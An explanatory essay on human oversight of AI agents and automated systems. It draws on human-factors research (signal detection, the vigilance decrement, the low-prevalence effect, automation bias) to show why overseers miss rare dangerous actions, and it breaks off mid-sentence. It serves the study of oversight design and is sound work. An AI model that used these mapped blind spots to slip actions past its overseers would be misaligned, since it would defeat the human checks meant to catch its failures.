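# Human oversight of AI that allows for human error: lessons from human-factors research

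## What does an overseer do, and where do safeguards assume that the overseer never fails?

Human oversight means monitoring an automated system and intervening to reduce risk. The overseer may be an operator at the control desk of a chemical plant, a safety driver in a self-driving test car, or a radiologist who checks the regions that a computer has marked on a scan. More recently, overseers have also begun to supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with tools, such as running commands or editing files. Organisations use overseers when a system is good enough to use but still needs supervision, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk.

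Overseers make mistakes too. Human-factors research, the study of how people perform when they work with machines, has measured those mistakes for about eighty years, and safety engineers have learned to build systems that tolerate many of them. Yet much oversight of AI still assumes that the person will notice every mistake the machine makes.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) reports on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, where psychologists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists tried to define human oversight. Their definition is monitoring and intervening in order to reduce risk sufficiently. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of the seminar, adds that someone must deliberately assign the role, so a colleague who happens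 to spot an error is not an overseer. The framework also judges oversight by whether it makes harms rarer or milder, which a signature that changes no outcome does not do.

Definitions of oversight differ slightly in scope. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) excludes general monitoring of a system's performance, whereas Gaube and colleagues include a developer who watches for a slow decline in a model's accuracy and retrains the model.

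An overseer may approve each action before the system takes it, like a parent who must tap "allow" each time a child wants to install an app. An overseer may instead watch while the system acts and interrupt it when necessary, like a driving instructor with a foot over the second brake pedal. Or the overseer may review actions afterwards, like a cardholder who reads the monthly statement and disputes a charge.

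A lapse of attention has a different effect in each case. If the parent taps without reading, the app is allowed. If the instructor looks away, the car carries on until the instructor intervenes, and there may be only a second to do so. The cardholder has plenty of time to check the statement, but the money has already gone, so the review helps only if somebody can reverse the charge or stop the next one.

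Large organisations usually need more than one kind of overseer. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report for one patient, a system designer looks for drift across many patients, and a compliance officer can order retraining based on patients' reports. Some failures, such as a tendency to treat one group worse than another, may not show in any single decision, so even a careful radiologist has little chance of catching them.

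### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight, which the Dagstuhl seminar also used: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it, and if the person knows which action that is, is able to carry it out and wants to. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, describes real failures of each kind in its survey *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

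Causal power means the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives the overseer no causal power. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

Epistemic access means that the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing and which intervention would help. Courts in the Basque Country, for example, gave judges a score estimating the risk of severe violence between partners, but judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret it.

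Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive. In their example, overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, making the oversight ineffective even though the overseer is neither lazy nor reckless. A similar problem seems to have contributed to a pedestrian's death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a television show on a phone when the car hit the pedestrian, and US accident investigators also faulted Uber for a design that did too little to keep the driver attentive.

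An overseer has fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risk and give due weight to everyone it affects. Robodebt, an Australian scheme, matched tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments. Its staff had the power and the understanding to stop wrong debt notices, but management's targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many employees passed notices on without proper review.

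In all four cases somebody appointed an overseer, but the organisation then withheld something the overseer needed. The conditions are therefore a useful checklist for designers and employers. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it a given setting requires. A capable and well-meaning person with a working stop button will still let some failures through. A safety case needs an estimate of how many, which the conditions do not provide.

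### Counting hits and misses

Signal detection theory, the mathematical theory psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, provides the terms for such an estimate. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. Suppose an AI agent proposes 100,000 actions, 1 in 1,000 of them is dangerous, and an overseer stops 90% of the dangerous ones and mistakenly stops 10% of the harmless ones. Every action then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is dangerous and whether the overseer stops it.

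| | Dangerous action (100) | Harmless action (99,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer stops it | Hit: 90 | False alarm: 9,990 |
| Overseer lets it through | Miss: 10 | Correct rejection: 89,910 |

A miss is a failure that the overseer let through. A false alarm is a harmless case that the overseer flagged or blocked. A "correct rejection" is a harmless case that the overseer let through, rightly rejecting the idea that anything was wrong. The base rate is the share of all cases that are failures, here 1 in 1,000, and it depends on the work, not on the overseer. Because the base rate is so low, fewer than 1 in 100 of the actions that this fairly good overseer stops are dangerous.

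Two properties of the overseer determine how the cases fall. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell dangerous actions from harmless ones. The decision criterion is how much evidence of danger the overseer wants to see before stopping an action. Psychologists usually measure sensitivity as

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of dangerous actions stopped, $F$ is the share of harmless actions stopped, and $z$ turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For the overseer in the table, $d'$ is 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.56. Now take a colleague with exactly the same sensitivity who wants more evidence before acting. That colleague might stop only half of the dangerous actions but also only about 0.5% of the harmless ones, some 520 needless stops instead of 9,990.

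A manager who looked only at hits would judge the colleague much worse and might order training in how to recognise danger, which would address the wrong problem. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes this point about decades of attention research. A detection rate can fall because sensitivity drops or because the criterion becomes stricter, and experimenters need to look at false alarms as well to tell which happened.

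Which of the two overseers has the better criterion depends on the costs. If one counts only the costs of mistakes, the best rule is to stop an action when the evidence is at least

$$\frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

times as likely to come from a dangerous action as from a harmless one, where $p$ is the base rate. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000 the first factor is 999. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, the overseer in the table is right to stop so much if a miss costs 999 times as much as a needless stop. The colleague who catches half is right if a miss costs about 37 times as much. So an overseer can miss half of all dangers while weighing the evidence perfectly sensibly, given what the organisation has led that person to believe about the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well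 people use AI at work, describes over-reliance and reflexive suspicion in just these terms, as criteria that do not suit the stakes, and points out that a test which scores only hits rewards suspicion.

Sensitivity depends on the interface as well as the overseer. An overseer cannot respond to a warning sign that the screen does not show, that arrives late, or that is scattered across several systems. Benk and Miller (2026) therefore propose judging an interface by how it affects the overseer's sensitivity and criterion.

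### The overseer who never misses

Of the same 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous. A perfect overseer lets none of these through, one who catches 90% lets through 10, and one who catches half lets through 50. People who write a safety plan that requires a person to approve every action, but don't state a hit rate, are in effect assuming a perfect overseer.

Few designers would defend the assumption that an overseer catches every dangerous action, but they make it implicitly when they leave out the overseer's error rate. This leads them to undercount misses. It also removes any safety reason to spend money on an agent that proposes fewer dangerous actions, since a perfect overseer would stop them all. With a real overseer, misses rise in proportion to the number of dangerous actions proposed. If the agent proposes 1,000 instead of 100, an overseer who catches 90% misses 100 instead of 10,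 and one who catches half misses 500 instead of 50.

According to EDPS, both the organisations that use automated decision systems and the people affected by them may assume that human operators will detect every anomaly. Its clearest example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. Some of the system's recommendations were unsafe or wrong, particularly for rare cancers and atypical patients. Its providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many oncologists lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it. EDPS adds that trust in the human check can lead an organisation to neglect testing.

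Regulators understandably ask for more oversight where more is at stake. For high-risk uses of personal data, a later checklist from EDPS (2026) calls for "more formalised, robust, and fail-safe oversight processes". A person watching a screen cannot be fail-safe, even if a process perhaps can be.

### Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why automating a process can add to the problems that people have in running it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, drew her examples mostly from process industries, with some from the flight deck.

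Bainbridge's argument starts with the designer, who may see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and so try to remove the operator from the system. But designers make errors too, and she noted that these can be a major source of operating trouble. More importantly, designers leave the operator with whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designers may have provided little support for them.

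Once a system is automated, the operator's job is broadly to monitor it and, when it goes wrong, to take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use, and a feel for what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get that feel, whereas an operator who has to step in suddenly acts on very little information. Because something has usually gone wrong by then, the operator needs more skill than normal operation requires, despite having had less practice.

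People are poorly suited to monitoring, even though it looks easier. They cannot pay effective attention for long to a display on which almost nothing happens. Making them write down the readings does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge saw a more serious irony in installing an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asking the operator to check its work. If the controller takes more factors into account than the operator can, and does so faster, nobody can follow its decisions in real time. The operator can only assess whether they look acceptable, using the same judgement that the company already considered inadequate. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

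Bainbridge drew on plant experience and other people's studies, not on an experiment of her own. "Impossible" is too strong for work in which checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can confirm a finished one in a minute or two. The claim fits best where checking a decision means making it all over again, under time pressure. Sterz and colleagues also point to studies in which operators did identify the errors of automated systems. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later essay that builds on Bainbridge, objects to treating human variability only as a liability, since procedures, training and automation would rarely work without people who adapt them to the case in hand. These points don't show that an overseer can be perfect, but they do suggest that removing the person altogether would lose something too.

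Bainbridge considered the two broad responses that remain. One is to improve the overseer's performance. She discussed alarms (if necessary "alarms on alarms"), displays that show the values a process should have, and regular practice, either through a short period of manual control in every shift or on a simulator. The other is to make the system depend less on that performance. She wrote that the plant should shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. The Dagstuhl participants also leaned towards the second response when they described human oversight as the last layer of risk mitigation, one that depends heavily on the other safeguards.

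The two responses can give the same protection. Raising the hit rate from 50% to 90% cuts the misses in the example from 50 to 10. Building an agent that proposes 20 dangerous actions instead of 100 also cuts them to 10, even if the overseer still catches only half.

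## Why do attentive people miss rare failures?

People catch fewer failures the longer they keep watch, and they catch a smaller share of them when failures are rare. Psychologists first measured the decline over time in the 1940s, with radar operators in mind. Rarity causes misses even when people can spend as long as they like on each case.

### The vigilance decrement

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he recreated the job's monotony in a laboratory. Observers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and responded whenever it jumped two steps at once. Double jumps came about 12 times per half-hour, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*. Detection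 dropped steeply in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. Mackworth published the result in 1948, and psychologists now call this decline the vigilance decrement. Current versions of the test typically show a drop of 10 to 15% in the first half-hour.

Lack of effort does not seem to explain the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over a long watch. In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement Mackworth found, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Even jumping spiders respond less as a long session goes on, and caffeine reduces their decline.

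Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think the task gives people so little to do that their minds wander, while others think watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention. The telephone call fits the first view better, since it interrupted the observers without giving them much rest. In a later experiment, interruptions of only 30 seconds every five minutes also greatly reduced the decline. But some studies found that people became worse at telling targets from non-targets mainly when events came quickly and each had to be compared with a remembered standard, which fits the second view. A third explanation, supported by a reanalysis of 30 studies, is that observers expect too many targets at first and report fewer as they learn how rare targets are. Klein and Feltmate conclude that several causes operate at once, to different degrees in different situations.

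Researchers also disagree about whether observers lose sensitivity or adopt a stricter criterion. Reviews in the 1970s mostly found a stricter criterion. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity usually fell as well. Critics replied that this could be an artefact. If observers make almost no false alarms at the start, a stricter criterion can lower only their hits, which looks like a loss of sensitivity under the standard formulas. In one test, people watched a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals, with some near misses mixed in. When the experimenters compared only the targets with the near misses, the loss of sensitivity disappeared and the stricter criterion remained. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, the most recent studies that analyse the whole response curve point to a stricter criterion and to lapses, when the observer does not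 respond to the display at all.

### Rare targets

Mackworth's double jump was over in an instant, so anyone whose mind wandered at that moment missed it, but a baggage image stays on the screen until the screener decides. In 2005 the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues tested whether rarity still matters when the image stays visible. Volunteers searched for tools in cluttered images made to resemble X-rays of luggage. Their misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a tool fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). False alarms fell. Vision researchers call the base rate "prevalence" and this result the low-prevalence effect.

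Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so that only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, knowing that it was a study, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

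The two settings differed in more than the base rate. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, so low motivation cannot explain the extra misses there. However, a false alarm in the laboratory sends nobody for further tests, so readers may have flagged cases more freely. They flagged 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, although this difference was not statistically significant. The published rates also imply a $d'$ of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic, so a stricter criterion may not fully explain the extra misses, though pooling 14 readers could account for some of the gap. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) suggests that rarity may cause perhaps half of the misses in breast screening, a rough estimate based on one study in one hospital.

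Wolfe also reports the effect in specialists who read cervical smears and in newly trained airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, but that figure does not separate the effect of the items being rare from the effect of their being hard to recognise.

### A stricter criterion and a shorter search

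Wolfe and Michael Van Wert proposed in 2010 that when targets are rare, searchers need more evidence before calling an item a target and give up sooner when they have found nothing. For example, someone looking for a lost key in a drawer that seldom holds keys might mistake a glint of metal for a coin and close the drawer after a quick look.

The evidence for the stricter criterion is strong. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, the criterion was stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while the average change in sensitivity was indistinguishable from zero. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. Most of the experiments used base rates of 2 to 5%, and few went below 1%.

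The evidence that people miss rare targets because they stop searching too early is more mixed. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students and found that those who searched longer before answering "absent" tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79. In mammography, researchers attribute 24 to 36% of missed targets to radiologists not searching the area that contained the lesion, according to *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* (2025). But forcing people to respond more slowly did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) attributes the effect in moving displays to how much evidence people need before they report a target, rather than to when they stop searching. An overseer who must spend a minimum time on each case may therefore still miss rare failures.

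Feedback makes the criterion shift larger. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was almost one standard deviation larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that no target was present, so people come to expect none. Without feedback, the shift disappears or reverses in some tasks. For example, people who sort ambiguous items one at a time may begin to count milder cases as targets when clear ones become scarce. Summary feedback after each block of images had no reliable effect, but all the evidence on it came from one publication.

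Most overseers do not get feedback after every case, so laboratory studies that provide it probably overstate the effect in the workplace. However, the radiologists in Boston received partial feedback at best and still missed more cancers in the clinic, which suggests that the effect does not depend on constant feedback.

### Why accurate overseers miss rare failures

A stricter criterion can be perfectly rational. Suppose that an overseer checks an AI agent's actions with a sensitivity of $d' = 2$ and simply wants to be right as often as possible, so that a miss counts no more than a false alarm. By the rule given earlier, the evidence must then favour danger by a factor of at least $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the base rate. If the evidence from dangerous and harmless actions forms two bell curves of equal width, the overseer should place the criterion at

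$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

standard deviations from the midpoint between the curves, towards the dangerous side. The share of dangerous actions caught is $\Phi(d'/2 - c)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

At a base rate of 50%, the logarithm is zero, the criterion is at the midpoint, and the overseer catches $\Phi(1)$, or 84%, of failures. At a base rate of 1%, the logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, and dividing it by 2 puts the criterion 2.3 standard deviations from the midpoint. The overseer then catches $\Phi(-1.3)$, or about 10%, of failures. The table gives the results for 100,000 actions.

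| Base rate | Dangerous actions | Criterion $c$ | Share caught | Missed (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 0 | 84% | 7,900 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1.1 | 46% | 5,400 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 2.3 | 10% | 900 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 3.5 | 0.7% | 99 |

The overseer is equally skilled in every row. At a base rate of 1%, this careful overseer is right about 99.05% of the time, while someone who approved everything unread would be right 99% of the time. Accuracy is therefore a poor target for people who look for rare failures.

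The best criterion also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If 1% of actions are dangerous and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the same rule gives a factor of 99/99, or 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the criterion returns to the midpoint and the overseer again catches 84% of dangerous actions. The overseer also stops 16% of harmless actions, so in 100,000 actions there are about 15,700 needless stops and 840 dangerous actions caught.

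Making an agent safer lowers the base rate of dangerous actions, which can also lower the overseer's hit rate. The earlier comparison between agents that propose 100 and 1,000 dangerous actions left out this effect by keeping the hit rate fixed. In the table, cutting the base rate from 10% to 1% removes nine-tenths of the dangerous actions but only about five-sixths of the misses. The safer agent is still clearly better, because fewer failures get through. But a hit rate that a company measured on an early, error-prone version may be much too high for a later one.

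Real people shift less than this formula implies. Wolfe's volunteers still caught 70% of the tools at a base rate of 1%, and the Boston radiologists caught 70% of the inserted cancers. Perhaps they gave misses more weight than false alarms, or did not fully adjust to how rare the targets were. The table therefore shows the direction of the effect and how large it can be, but does not predict how many failures a particular overseer will catch.

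### Rewards for finding rare targets

If people set their criterion for reporting a target by the consequences of errors, a larger personal penalty for misses should make them catch more. Several experiments have tested this. Kunar and colleagues describe one in which people earned money for correct answers and lost it for missing a target, and the low-prevalence effect shrank. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) had online volunteers look for any of three targets under a time limit and earn points that counted as entries to a £25 lottery. When rarer targets earned more points, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets earned the same. Rarity still affected performance more than reward did, and two other teams had obtained results that conflicted with the earlier evidence that rewards help.

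Researchers have also tested incentives other than money. Kunar and colleagues asked students to look for cancers in mammograms and falsely told some of them that they were missing about 40%, when most people missed 20%. Those students then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without did not change. When the false feedback covered both kinds of error, false alarms rose and misses did not fall. Signing a pledge to do their best helped students find letters but not cancers. Stressing the medical importance of the task reduced missed cancers, which seems to conflict with Mackworth's finding that exhortation had no effect. However, the students had no medical training or patients, so they may have learned something about the stakes that a radiologist already knows.

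Signal detection theory would predict the false-feedback result. An incentive can lead people to act on weaker evidence, but it does not by itself make the evidence clearer. Bursts of practice with frequent targets also raised false alarms along with hits. An organisation that rewards overseers for catching failures should therefore expect more needless stops, and has to decide how many it will accept.

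### From images to text, code and logs

Nearly all of these experiments used pictures or simple signals, whereas people who oversee AI agents mostly read text, code and logs. The base-rate calculation still applies, because it holds for any yes-or-no judgement on uncertain evidence. There is also some direct evidence from words and symbols, since the stricter criterion appeared in the experiment with animal names, and the 1995 meta-analysis found declines in sensitivity with letters and digits as well as with lights and tones. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* (2023) treats reading security alerts as a vigilance task, because analysts spend long, monotonous periods sifting alerts that are mostly false. However, judging one word at a time is very different from reviewing a 300-line code change.

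A volunteer looking for a letter T knows exactly what a T looks like, but a code reviewer may have to find a fault that nobody has described in advance. The reviewer can read the faulty line carefully without seeing what is wrong with it. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between never looking at a target and looking at it without recognising it. Failures of recognition probably matter more in code than in luggage, which would mean lower sensitivity, and lower sensitivity makes rarity more damaging. At a base rate of 10%, the accuracy-seeking overseer with a $d'$ of 2 catches 46% of failures, but one with a $d'$ of 1 catches less than 5%.

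The vigilance decrement may carry over to code review less well than the effect of rarity, because reading code is more varied than watching a clock and the reader sets the pace. Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that the decrement may not occur when professionals read real mammograms, possibly because the work matters to them. The effect of rarity did appear in the clinic, so it is safer to expect that effect than the decrement in other skilled work.

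An agent's failures also come in many kinds, and each kind is rarer than failures as a whole. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a luggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who reliably catches an agent's common mistakes may miss one that occurs once in a thousand actions.

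## Why do people check reliable automation less well?

Boredom and the rarity of failures make people miss them even when no machine is helping. A machine that is usually right also gives people a reason not to check. Someone who notices almost every problem when working alone may miss many of them when an automated aid is also monitoring.

Researchers distinguish two ways this happens. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants, as when a driver stops reading road signs because the satnav is usually right. Automation bias means following the system's output when other available information shows it to be wrong, as when a driver sees a no-entry sign but still follows the satnav's route.

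Complacency and automation bias can be hard to tell apart. Someone watching a car follow its satnav the wrong way up a one-way street can't tell whether the driver failed to check the signs or saw them and followed the satnav anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of the subject, therefore distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, which is much like complacency, people never consult contrary evidence that is readily accessible. In the strong form, they know about the evidence and still follow the machine.

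Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap, because both depend on where people direct their attention. When people also have manual tasks, they attend to those and neglect the automated one. They may then never look at the evidence that the machine is wrong, or look at it without taking it in. Both experts and novices showed these effects, and practice alone did not eliminate complacency.

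### Experiments in flight simulators

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people whose routine was constant were much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than the people whose routine varied.

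When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. Boredom cannot explain the result, since people did better with less to do. Some routines in the constant condition were consistently unreliable, which suggests that people check less when a system is predictable, not only when it is reliable.

In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who had an automated aid with people who did not. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while responding to gauges and points on a map. Half had an aid that announced each event and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

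The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 41% of those six, while students without it missed 3%, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Skitka's team calls these misses errors of omission. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed 65% of them. The team calls following such an instruction an error of commission.

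Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. Skitka reports the average number of correct responses for all 100 events and for the 88 on which the aid was right, and subtracting the second from the first gives the average for the other 12.

| Average correct responses | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 12 events on which the aid was wrong | 11.8 | 5.6 |
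| All 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it was right and removed about 6 on the 12 where it was wrong. The students were better off without the aid only if an error on one of those 12 events does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on one of the other 88.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability, so excessive faith in it does not explain these errors. On average, they thought it announced only about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They followed it anyway, and those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

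Skitka then tested whether people discount contrary evidence or fail to look for it. In the test, 70 students read about a damaged aircraft whose computer indicated a fault in one engine while the gauges indicated a fault in the other. The experimenters told them how reliable each source was and varied those figures over 18 choices. The students showed no overall preference for the computer and usually followed the more reliable source. A scenario about a car gave the same overall result. This suggests that the students in the simulator mostly failed to look for contrary evidence, which is the weak form of automation bias. However, the written scenarios had no time pressure or competing tasks, so they cannot rule out the strong form in a real cockpit.

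Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which a warning message falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire they could check. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards, they said that a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, so they knew the rule but did not apply it.

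### Wrong advice in medicine

The gauges in Skitka's simulator were always right, so anyone who looked at them knew what to do. A mammogram is more ambiguous, and a radiologist who disagrees with an AI system has to rely on personal judgement. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

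| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the 12 images wrong. The drop overstates the harm, though. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study did not test the radiologists without AI, so correct suggestions may have improved some of the ratings in the left-hand figures. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, adds that systems in clinical use make far fewer than 12 errors in 40, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients.

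In a later study that recorded where people looked, Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues had ten readers interpret 60 mammogram cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the tool failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

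The readers' eye movements changed much less than their decisions. In those 14 cases, they spent about 10% less time looking (0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, each lasting 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56), while their sensitivity fell by almost half. These are averages over the whole image, so they could hide a larger change at the cancer. But they suggest that many readers looked at the unmarked area and decided it was harmless.

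The readers did not just copy the tool. In healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, they were right more often with AI than without it (39% against 21%). In one such case, the tool gave the marked areas suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%, and the number of readers who wrongly marked something fell from six without AI to two with it. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. If so, the tool made readers more reluctant to call anything cancer, which reduced false alarms but also made them more likely to overlook cancers the tool had missed.

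Text from a language model can also mislead doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o if they chose. Half of the physicians were offered error-free advice, while for the other half the experimenters inserted serious errors in three of the six cases. About 70% consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and the physicians who received the faulty advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course therefore did not make them immune, but whether it helped is unknown because the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

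These experiments measure what happens when the advice is wrong, so they provide little evidence about whether it helps overall. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, almost 106,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard two readers. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and took 44% less reading work. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group. People can therefore be prone to automation bias and still do better with a good system than without one.

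### Do people trust machines more than colleagues?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the medical results show the effect of bad information from any source, not a special trust in machines. A wrong diagnosis in a referral letter may mislead a doctor too. If they are right, "automation bias" is a misleading name for a general weakness in how people take advice.

The most direct test is to give people the same wrong advice and change only its stated source. Susanne Gaube and colleagues did this in 2021, telling some physicians that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. Sánchez reports that the wrong advice harmed diagnostic accuracy about equally in both groups. Similarly, the students in Skitka's written scenarios did not favour the computer over the gauges.

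Doctors can also trust a machine too little. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with or without GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so physicians who followed it blindly would have scored much higher. Sánchez suggests that advice helps less when checking it takes nearly as much reasoning as making the diagnosis unaided, though the trial did not test this explanation.

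People also make errors of omission when no machine is involved. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watched a screen for brief flashes and made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. People seem to make less effort when another person or a machine shares the job.

The objection is therefore persuasive about the cause, at least for the medical studies. But a wrong approval does the same harm whether the overseer trusted a machine or a colleague, so organisations that rely on an overseer have no reason to be reassured. The cause does affect the choice of remedy. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" addresses an attitude to machines that may not be the problem, while a quick way to check an answer would help regardless of who or what gave it.

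### Is it rational to check a reliable machine less?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a different objection in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). A person monitoring several displays cannot watch all of them constantly. How often they should look at each one depends on how often it fails and how serious a missed failure would be, so they should look at a reliable display less often. Even someone who does this perfectly will miss failures that happen between looks. To show complacency, an experimenter must therefore compare how often people looked with how often they should have, because missed failures alone don't prove it.

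A simple calculation shows how much the objection can explain. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of a system's outputs are faulty, a check catches a fault with probability $h$, an undetected fault costs $L$, and a check costs $c$. Checking an output is worthwhile when
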